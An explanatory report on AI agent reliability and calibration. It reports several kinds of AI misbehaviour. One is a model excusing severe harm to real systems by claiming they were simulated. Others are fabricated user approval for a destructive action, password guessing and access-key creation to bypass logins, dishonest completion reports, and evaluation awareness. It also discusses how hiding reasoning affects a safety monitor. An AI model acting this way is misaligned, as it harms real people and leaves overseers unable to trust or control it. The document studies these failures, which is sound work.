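Anthropic used two tools to look for signs that Mythos 5 internally represented the systems as real. Such signs would make its claims about a simulation look less like an error and more like an excuse. The first tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a written description. The second measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

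Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them (19%) the first tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The second tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often in sentences that described a simulation (11.6% of positions) than in comparable sentences (8.2%).

These results are hard to interpret because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the assessment gives no figure for how often it would produce "this is real" when the environment really was simulated. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether 19% is high. The tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers as building a justification for continuing, but this happened reliably in only 103 of 2,430 answers. Anthropic points out that those answers *were* arguments for continuing, so the tool may have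 been summarizing them. Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly in favour of hidden doubts.

Questioning the models also has a weakness, because the wording affects their answers. When the researchers told the research model that it had treated evidence for a simulation as decisive and explained away the rest, every answer acknowledged at least some bias, and 28% changed the model's earlier conclusion about the internet. These answers could reflect insight or agreement with the questioner.

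Convincing reasoning can also mislead a second model. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 over the recordings. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw just the messages, actions and results. However, the monitor would have caught the research model's attack only because that model eventually wrote in its reasoning about the harm it had done. Hiding the reasoning from a monitor therefore isn't a general solution.

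### Later models

Anthropic built simulated exercises resembling the incidents and used an automated tester to try to draw out bad behaviour. One set of exercises had no solution within the permitted scope. Another, unrelated to cybersecurity, could be completed only by testing or breaking the boundary of the agent's environment. A third set, made up of 12 scenarios, measured biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, with 60 runs per model.

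| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to cross the boundary | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | about 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | about 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | about 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | about 1.6 |

The two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. Mythos 5 had a slightly lower bias score than Opus 4.7 but was almost four times as likely to do severe harm. Biased reasoning alone therefore can't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly. Its greater tendency to act on a convenient conclusion probably matters too.

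Whenever the later models did something severely harmful, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. This makes the results hard to apply to the real world, where the same statement would be false. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

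Restarting the later models inside the original recordings is more realistic, but they then have to continue another model's work. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. In the research model's recording, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did.

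Anthropic could not find a single cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as deciding that a rule doesn't matter because the tests won't check it, appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes. They did not become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded them directly. In some episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless acts by reasoning that a website was only a mock-up. The website was in fact a mock-up, and Mythos 5 may have learned to assume the same whenever it was unsure.

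The company also admits that it made a mistake in leaving out some training tasks it had prepared for the final version of Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company dropped them partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Training also penalized the final version for asking unnecessary questions. A comparison version trained with more of the impossible tasks and similar ones had an average bias score of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

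Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Separately, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, but they had no access to the material from the investigation.

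### Why the incidents don't give a rate

Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but the chance that an agent will misread such evidence could be much higher, because most of the agents may never have come across a real system. If only 20 did, the failure rate would be 30%, and if 2,000 did, it would be 0.3%. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents reached real systems and left them alone.

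Its first search also missed some transcripts, including the one with the Opus 4.6 incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as these four. But a search for harm like this would miss cases where an agent assumed it had permission without checking and happened to be right.

The rate is easier to estimate for the UK incident because UK AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, in 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and about 1% for the other models combined. These rates come from only one challenge, run with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off.

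Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything. Testing that claim requires records of what agents do in everyday work, because neither seven runs of security exercises nor simulations designed to provoke the behaviour can confirm or refute it.

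## What everyday use and developers' own reports show

Developers can study everyday use directly because they hold records of it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined Claude Code, a tool in which Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands for a user. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks its own stops outnumbered user interruptions by more than two to one.

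### Why Claude stopped and why users interrupted

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the study's most common reasons on each side:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of its stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
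| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Claude evidently adjusts how often it asks questions to the difficulty of the task, but that doesn't mean it stops at the right moments. Suppose that 20 of 100 complex tasks have a gap that only the user can fill. One agent asks a question in 15 of those 20 tasks, and another asks in 15 of the other 80. Both ask in 15% of tasks, so they look the same in a usage record that counts only questions. Tests that delete a known detail would reveal the difference, because the researchers know where the gaps are.

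An agent might also ask more questions on complex tasks without any sense of its own uncertainty. It may habitually offer a choice whenever it sees two ways to do something, and complex tasks involve more of those choices.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features also affect how often it stops. In Claude Code's plan mode, for example, Claude proposes a plan before it changes anything. The study also relies on Claude to classify sessions in which another copy of Claude did the work.

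Users' interruptions give a rough idea of what Claude missed. If Claude stops 200 times on complex tasks for every 100 interruptions, and the shares in the table apply to those tasks, Claude would ask about a vague request 26 times, while users would step in 32 times with missing context or corrections. Users would therefore fill in many gaps themselves, but this doesn't prove that Claude misses more gaps than it finds, because some of its 70 offers of a choice would also prevent wrong guesses.

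The number of interruptions also depends on how closely users are watching. New users let Claude act without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupt more often, probably because new users can correct Claude when it asks for approval. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users let more than 90% of steps proceed without intervening. If Claude makes a wrong assumption in one of those steps and the user discovers it a week later, the error won't appear in the interruption count.

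### Decisions the user never made

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

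Claude therefore made about 30% of the planning decisions. Some of these were probably premature assumptions, but the study doesn't report how many, because it didn't record whether the user had left the choice to Claude or whether Claude disclosed it. Claude also took the most actions between messages when it made most of the plan itself, about 16 compared with about 10 overall, so a wrong assumption about the goal could affect a lot of work before the user could object.

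The study also counted how many sessions ended in *verified success*, meaning that a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users the model rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for those it rated intermediate or higher. The model judged far more sessions to be at least partly successful: 77% of novices' sessions and 91–92% of the others. So in most sessions, the success was only partial or the transcript had no hard evidence of it. That doesn't make Claude's reports false, since many tasks have no test to pass.

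The link between expertise and success may come partly from the method. The model's expertise ratings were based in part on what users asked Claude to verify, and a transcript is more likely to show passing tests if the user asked Claude to run them. The Claude Code figures in both studies cover only interactive sessions. In automated runs, which make up a substantial share of use, the agent may have nobody to ask.

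### Measures of false reports

Before releasing a model, developers usually publish a *system card*, a long report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, defines several kinds of misleading report:

- **False completion claim:** the model claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't.
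- **Input hallucination:** the model invents or materially misrepresents the contents of files, tool results or earlier messages from the user.
- **Important omission:** the model fails to mention something that the user would clearly find important.

The agent in the Marlow example made the second of these errors when it dropped the word "unconfirmed" from the directory entry. Stopping at the first page wouldn't count as any of the three errors, as long as the agent didn't claim to have checked further.

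Anthropic measured these behaviours in an automated audit. For each model under test, Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual safety training ran about 4,100 simulated sessions, and Mythos 5 scored every session on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false completion claims and hallucinated inputs less than earlier models. Relying on Mythos 5 is a weakness of the audit, because that model had explained away contrary evidence in the security-test incidents.

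The scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users would meet the problem. The judge scores every session for every behaviour, even when the behaviour is unlikely to come up. Suppose only 5% of sessions give a model a chance to claim false success, and it does so every time, seriously enough to score 9 out of 10. If it scores 1 in all the others, its average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.4, which looks excellent.

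Anthropic used a separate classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. It would also miss many answers that the agent hadn't checked enough, because an agent that reports an unchecked date as fact hasn't contradicted its own actions.

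Another Anthropic test produced very different figures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing the June system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 is about 140 times its rate on the training measure. The newer models did better on both tests, but the rate of false reports depends on the test, so a buyer who compared one developer's 0.2% with another's 5% from a different test could easily choose the less honest model.

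Rates from real use have a similar problem. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). In one case, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The rate per session can be higher than the rate per completion, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one session. At 0.01% per completion, about 1% of sessions with 100 completions would include such an event, if the events were independent.

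### A missing password

Anthropic found that in a small fraction of the tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate a graphical desktop, the model faced a login screen but had no password, a gap that an agent can hardly fail to notice. These tasks rewarded the model for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", or in extreme cases for creating new access keys to get around the login.

Anthropic then tested its models on other login screens, in environments that had not shown this fault during training. Every model tried to guess the login details in every run, and in about 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways of breaking in. This is a failure of control, not of monitoring, because an agent that guesses a password has detected that it lacks one and could have reported that instead.

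This is more direct evidence than the study of invented citations that rewards encourage guessing, because Anthropic saw the reward favour the guesses during training. It isn't a controlled experiment, though, because there was no comparison model trained without the faulty tasks. Anthropic later reviewed its desktop training environments and found that around half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. It removed those environments from future training until it could improve them.

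### The newest model

Reports on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, describe errors of judgement that a count of false statements would miss. In one exercise, teams used the model to work on difficult biology problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and to the relative importance of technical details. The model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited papers that had little to do with the problem.

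The model may also stop too soon. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, cites the system card as reporting that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. But quitting is an error only if the model could have run a useful experiment, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it could.

Audits of the newest models are also harder to interpret because the models often recognize that they are being tested. By one measure, based on Mythos 5.2's internal activity, this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit sessions, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might report its work more honestly in an audit than in ordinary use.

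### Answering more and admitting less

System cards also report how often models admit that they don't know a fact, usually with questions they must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If that score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, only about half of the additional answers were right.

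This kind of net score discourages wild guesses, but declining a set of questions earns the same score as answering them all and getting half wrong. The difference may matter to someone who relies on the answers.

A model can also rank first for knowledge while being fairly poor at admitting ignorance. Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, an outside test that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only 15th on the part of the test that measures how often a model declines to answer instead of getting the answer wrong. An invented example shows how both can be true:

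| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong | Share of questions not answered correctly that it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Model B | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 | 14% |

Model A has the better net score because it answers twice as many questions correctly. When it lacks the answer, though, it usually guesses, while Model B usually declines to answer. An agent built on Model A might therefore be less likely to search when it needs to, but these tests can't confirm that because they give the models no tools.

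### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish the standards they want their models to meet. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low, which is broader than matching percentages to results.

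Under the constitution, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working on a long task, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse, rather than stop at every doubt, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. This advice fits the earlier comparison between the drawbacks of asking and of disclosing an assumption.

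It also says Claude should avoid motivated reasoning when it meets an obstacle and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. Mythos 5 did the opposite in the security-test incidents, so a written standard is not enough to produce this behaviour.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike an accuracy score, this ranking treats the last three as different outcomes, but it doesn't specify how heavily to penalize a wrong answer.

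Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the model should also state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Neither Anthropic's classifier for contradictory reports nor the tests of factual recall would credit an agent for stating an assumption. The closest is the audit's measure of important omissions, which could penalize an agent for hiding an assumption.

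## Trials of prompts, tools and rules around the model

Developers and users can also try to correct an agent without retraining it, by rewording its prompt, giving it another tool or adding a rule to the harness. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compared several of these changes in one experiment with a search tool that was set up to fail.

### Searching with a broken tool

The agents answered trivia questions that each required two facts. For each question, an agent could search a private collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. It had eight actions, including its answer. When the search tool was broken, it returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Depending on the run, the tool never worked, always worked, recovered after one, two or three failures, or failed from the third result on. An agent would therefore do badly in some runs if it always gave up early or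 if it never gave up.

The researchers recorded the agents' judgements by copying the conversation after each result, asking the copy whether that result was useful or useless, and then discarding the copy. The working agent never saw the question, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next.

Every model whose judgements were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of the models also recognized good results, calling a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when it first came up (57% for Qwen2.5-7B). But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and searched on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of actions on 282 of 284 questions, but when the harness forced it to answer after the five useless results, it got 114 of the 284 right.

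The agents might have judged that more searching would help, so the researchers also asked them to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama 3.1 8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Why an agent stopped

An agent's success rate doesn't show what made it stop. Nor is it enough to check whether agents stop more often after long runs of useless results than after short ones. Long runs come later, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to be responding to them. The researchers instead compared different histories at the same step:

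| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | useless | useless | useless | useless |
| History B | useless | useful | useless | useless |

Suppose an agent answers next in 30% of runs with history A and 10% of runs with history B. Its *time-matched contrast* is 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, so it stops more readily when useless results have piled up. An agent that only counts steps would answer equally often with either history and score zero. An agent that stops because it has found something useful would score below zero, which could be reasonable. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three smallest models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02.

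They then tried the following changes:

- **Permission:** the prompt allowed the agent to answer from memory.
- **Budget:** the prompt added the number of actions left and a warning that an unanswered question counted as wrong.
- **Rule in words:** the prompt gave permission and told the agent to answer after five useless results in a row.
- **Price:** the prompt stated the budget and a charge of 0.05 points per search, against 1 point for a right answer.
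- **Running count:** the harness showed the agent how many results in a row it had judged useless.
- **Enforced rule:** after five such results, the harness left the agent no action except answering.

The table gives the average success rate over all six patterns of failure, with the time-matched contrast in brackets:

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
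| None | 19.2% (−0.11) | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| Permission | 21.3% (−0.16) | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Budget | 32.8% (−0.18) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Rule in words | 20.6% (−0.31) | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
| Price | 32.6% (−0.18) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Running count | 36.0% (−0.24) | 26.6% (−0.14) | 42.6% (−0.15) | not tested |
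| Enforced rule | 23.7% (+0.33) | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |
| Budget and enforced rule | 37.5% (+0.21) | 33.7% (+0.27) | 47.8% (+0.20) | 57.8% (+0.19) |

Only the enforced rule, alone or with the budget, gave every model a positive contrast. This was almost guaranteed, because the harness did the stopping. The other results are more informative. No prompt produced a positive contrast in every model, and even a visible count of useless results didn't lead the smaller models to stop in response to it.

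The stated budget raised success about as much as the enforced rule for most models, and more for Qwen2.5-7B. But the three smallest models mostly waited until the budget was nearly used up to answer. When the tool never worked, 51–79% of their answers came on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the stated budget to 16 actions, these models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and searched roughly twice as much, but did not succeed more often. With the enforced rule, they answered at the same point as before the budget was doubled.

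Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66.3% of 200 questions right when the prompt stated a price, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 51.8% with neither. It answered almost every question, regardless of the evidence. Only the runs with a price included a reminder about the answer format, which might explain much of their five-point lead over the enforced rule.

### A good moment to stop, followed by a guess

These scores reward guessing, because an agent that replied "the search tool seems to be broken, and I couldn't confirm this" would have scored zero. After five useless results, an agent can only answer from memory, and Haiku got 60% of those forced answers wrong. Even the correct ones were insufficiently verified. The enforced rule therefore stops the search at a sensible point but then makes the agent guess. A harness could require the agent to report the failure instead, but the experiment didn't test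 that.

The rule's threshold also has to suit the tool. The researchers chose a threshold of five for a tool that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%.

In another test, the researchers added a slower, more expensive search tool that always worked, which helped some agents more than others. When the main tool never worked, Qwen3-32B had switched to the alternative by its fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama 3.1 8B had done so on only 17%. Disabling the main tool after five useless results raised Llama's average success rate from 33.4% to 38.8%.

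Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. The researchers hadn't saved most of its judgements, so they compared runs by when the tool had broken down. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had been failing for longer. But it still ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. With a tool that never worked, the rule raised its success from 40% to 51%. Averaged over all the patterns, the rule raised its success by 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 questions.

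Longer reasoning was less helpful. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool never worked, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 47% of the time.

The main results also held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. They are still strongest for small open models on tasks of eight actions, with failures that are easy to recognize. When the broken tool returned paragraphs on the right topic, the open models judged them less accurately, correctly calling 84–97% useless, but were somewhat more likely to stop after making that judgement. An agent on a day-long software task faces much subtler failures than either of these.

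### Using doubt to trigger a second look

The enforced rule depends on the agent's verdicts on search results. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use its confidence in each proposed action instead. They call their method a dual-process framework, after the idea in psychology that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. It works as follows:

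1. The agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains any doubts. All of this stays in the record that it reads at later steps.
2. If its confidence reaches a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the harness carries out the action.
3. If its confidence is lower, the harness has the agent make three new attempts that address the doubts it gave.
4. The harness adds up the confidence behind each different action, divides by three and picks the action with the highest score.

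For example, two attempts might propose opening a drawer, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, while a third proposes going to the desk, with confidence 0.95. The drawer scores 0.50 and the desk 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer. This scoring favours agreement between attempts over a single confident attempt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on 140 household tasks and 140 shopping tasks, both simulated:

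| Method | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote among six attempts | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Stored doubts only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection at low confidence only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full framework | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The majority vote, which ignored confidence, achieved more than half of the full framework's improvement on both kinds of task, so much of the benefit may come from making several attempts. Agreement between attempts by one model is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that perfectly correlated votes count for no more than one vote.

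Reflection can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete. On the household tasks, the framework completed 20 of the 51 that the plain agent had failed, but failed 5 of the 89 that the plain agent had completed. (The paper's main text gives these changes as 14.3% of failures and 3.6% of successes, but they are percentages of all 140 tasks.) In one case, an agent correctly identified a pen, then raised the possibility during reflection that it was a pencil, and wandered off until it ran out of steps.

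Reflection raised the agent's confidence more than nine times out of ten, often by more in runs that later failed. Zhang and colleagues use the term "delusional confirmation" for cases where the agent convinces itself that a bad plan is good. The agent's confidence after reflection is therefore a poor guide to whether the reflection worked.

The threshold controls how much extra work the agent does. In a separate test, raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the number of reflections from about 1,000 to 2,100, and each reflection involved several attempts. The success rate rose from 87.9% to 92.1%, a gain of about six tasks. Raising the threshold further to 0.95 led to slightly more reflections and slightly fewer successes.

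All this assumes that the agent's confidence is low at the steps where it is going wrong. On the household tasks, the plain agent's confidence at its last step separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.91, while Kaddour and colleagues measured only 0.51–0.58 for finished software patches. The difference may arise because an agent in a simulated kitchen can see whether the apple is in the fridge. But confidence at the last step comes too late to correct the run. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs with a budget of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. A threshold on such a weak signal would trigger reflection at nearly random steps.

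Zhang and colleagues also tested the framework on long research reports, where it scored 52.1 out of 100, compared with 50.6 for the best rival. They left out the benchmark's measure of citation quality, so the score doesn't show whether the reports were better supported.

### Asking for help with a guarantee

An agent can use its confidence to decide when to ask a person, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) showed how with KnowNo, a system for robots that take spoken or written instructions. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold. The robot acts if one option remains and asks the person to choose if several do.

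The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has nine such cases, and the model gave the right option these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10.

For N cases and an acceptable failure rate ε, the threshold is the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With nine cases and a failure rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot uses it.

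The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability the model gives its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It has at least an 80% chance of ranking in the top eight, which puts it at or above the threshold. The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a system with a worse model has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model with GPT-3.5, the system still met its target of 85%, but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

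The past cases also account for possibilities the model overlooked, because they show how often the right answer was "an option not listed here".

An agent may have to ask many questions to be reliable. Ren and colleagues tested a robot on sorting food by a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot completed 74% of its tasks by asking for help in 92% of them and at 58% of individual steps. When it never asked, it completed 38%.

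### When the guarantee fails

A conformal guarantee holds on average across all prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, a 2026 paper, warns that this average can hide poor results on hard prompts. For example, if nine in ten prompts are easy, a system could meet a 90% guarantee by including the right option for 98% of easy prompts and only 18% of hard ones.

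The guarantee also holds only if the new cases resemble the old ones. If an office agent's threshold is based on last year's requests, the guarantee doesn't apply when a new department starts using the agent. The person must also answer correctly, as Ren and colleagues assumed in their experiments. Their guarantee further assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the action it chooses.

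*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that standard conformal methods cover individual predictions, not sequences of them. If each step of a ten-step task has a 95% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole task could be as low as 50%, because the 5% risks can add up. A developer could restore the overall guarantee to 95% by requiring 99.5% at each step, but the agent would then ask many more questions.

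Ren and colleagues found a less wasteful method, which treats each past task as a single case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If that lowest value passes the threshold, every other step in the task does too, so one threshold covers the whole task. The method requires labelled examples of complete tasks, and labelling 400 of them took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single steps. Tasks on the open web would be much harder to label, because an agent may take a hundred steps and never the same ones twice.

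Later methods extend the idea to groups of models. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to several models that debate a question, which requires 12 model calls for three models and four rounds. Its guarantee holds only for a round chosen in advance, so a harness that checked the result after every round and stopped when it seemed good would lose it. Lin and colleagues describe statistical tests that stay valid under such repeated checking, but consider that building them for agents, whose actions determine what evidence they see next, is an open problem.

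### Telling the user what is uncertain

An agent that doesn't resolve its uncertainty can still report it to the user. Zhang and colleagues warn that users may take a high confidence score as a guarantee that an answer is correct. Experiments with people suggest that the way an agent expresses uncertainty matters.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

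Users also judge an answer by features unrelated to its accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers any better. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An agent's report is usually long, and its length alone may make users trust it too much.

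People who know that an AI system's answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI system. Confidence scores helped people trust the system more when it was more reliable, but didn't make their final predictions more accurate.

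For this reason, a list of assumptions, or of things the agent didn't check, could be more useful than a percentage. A user who reads "I assumed you meant the Leeds company" knows what to correct, unlike one who reads "70% confident". But these three experiments tested hedges and confidence on single answers, so they don't show whether people read such lists at the end of a long task.

The earlier calculation about disclosure assumed that reading an assumption takes half a minute and that learning of a wrong one early saves 45 minutes. On those figures, disclosing an assumption saves time on average if it has more than a 1.1% chance of being wrong (0.5/45). If the user skims the list and notices only one wrong assumption in ten, the threshold rises to 11%. An agent that lists every trivial choice therefore makes the user more likely to miss the important ones. It would do better to start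 with the assumptions that are both doubtful and likely to waste a lot of time if wrong.

A harness could write part of such a report without relying on the agent's judgement. It records every search and every page the agent opens, so it could show the user that the founding date is based on one directory page and that the agent never opened the company register.

### What the remedies require

| Remedy | What it requires | Main cost or risk |
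|---|---|---|
| Stated budget, price or rule | A change to the prompt | The agent may wait for the deadline or guess early |
| Enforced stopping rule | Control of the harness and a threshold that suits the tool | Three to five short extra model calls per question; gives up on tools that recover late |
| Reflection at low confidence | Confidence that is lower at the bad steps | Several extra attempts at each doubtful step; sometimes undoes good decisions |
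| Conformal request for help | Hundreds of labelled cases like the new ones, and a person who answers correctly | Frequent questions |
| Report of doubts and assumptions | A user who reads it and can act on it | The user's time |

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* found that a harness could often search the agent's reasoning for phrases that dismissed a result instead of asking the model about it, which avoided nearly all of the extra model calls. For three of the four open models, this worked about as well as asking. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely wrote down what it thought of a result. A crude check of how many words a result shared with the question did about as well as asking the three smallest models.

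Other remedies suit particular failures. Letting an agent abandon an impossible task takes only a command and a line in the prompt. LiveLedger, the running record of which requirements the evidence supports, needs an update after every search. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a review that looks for bugs cost $0.52 per task and an ordinary review cost $0.23. The bug review is cheap if it prevents a serious error, though it may not help every model.

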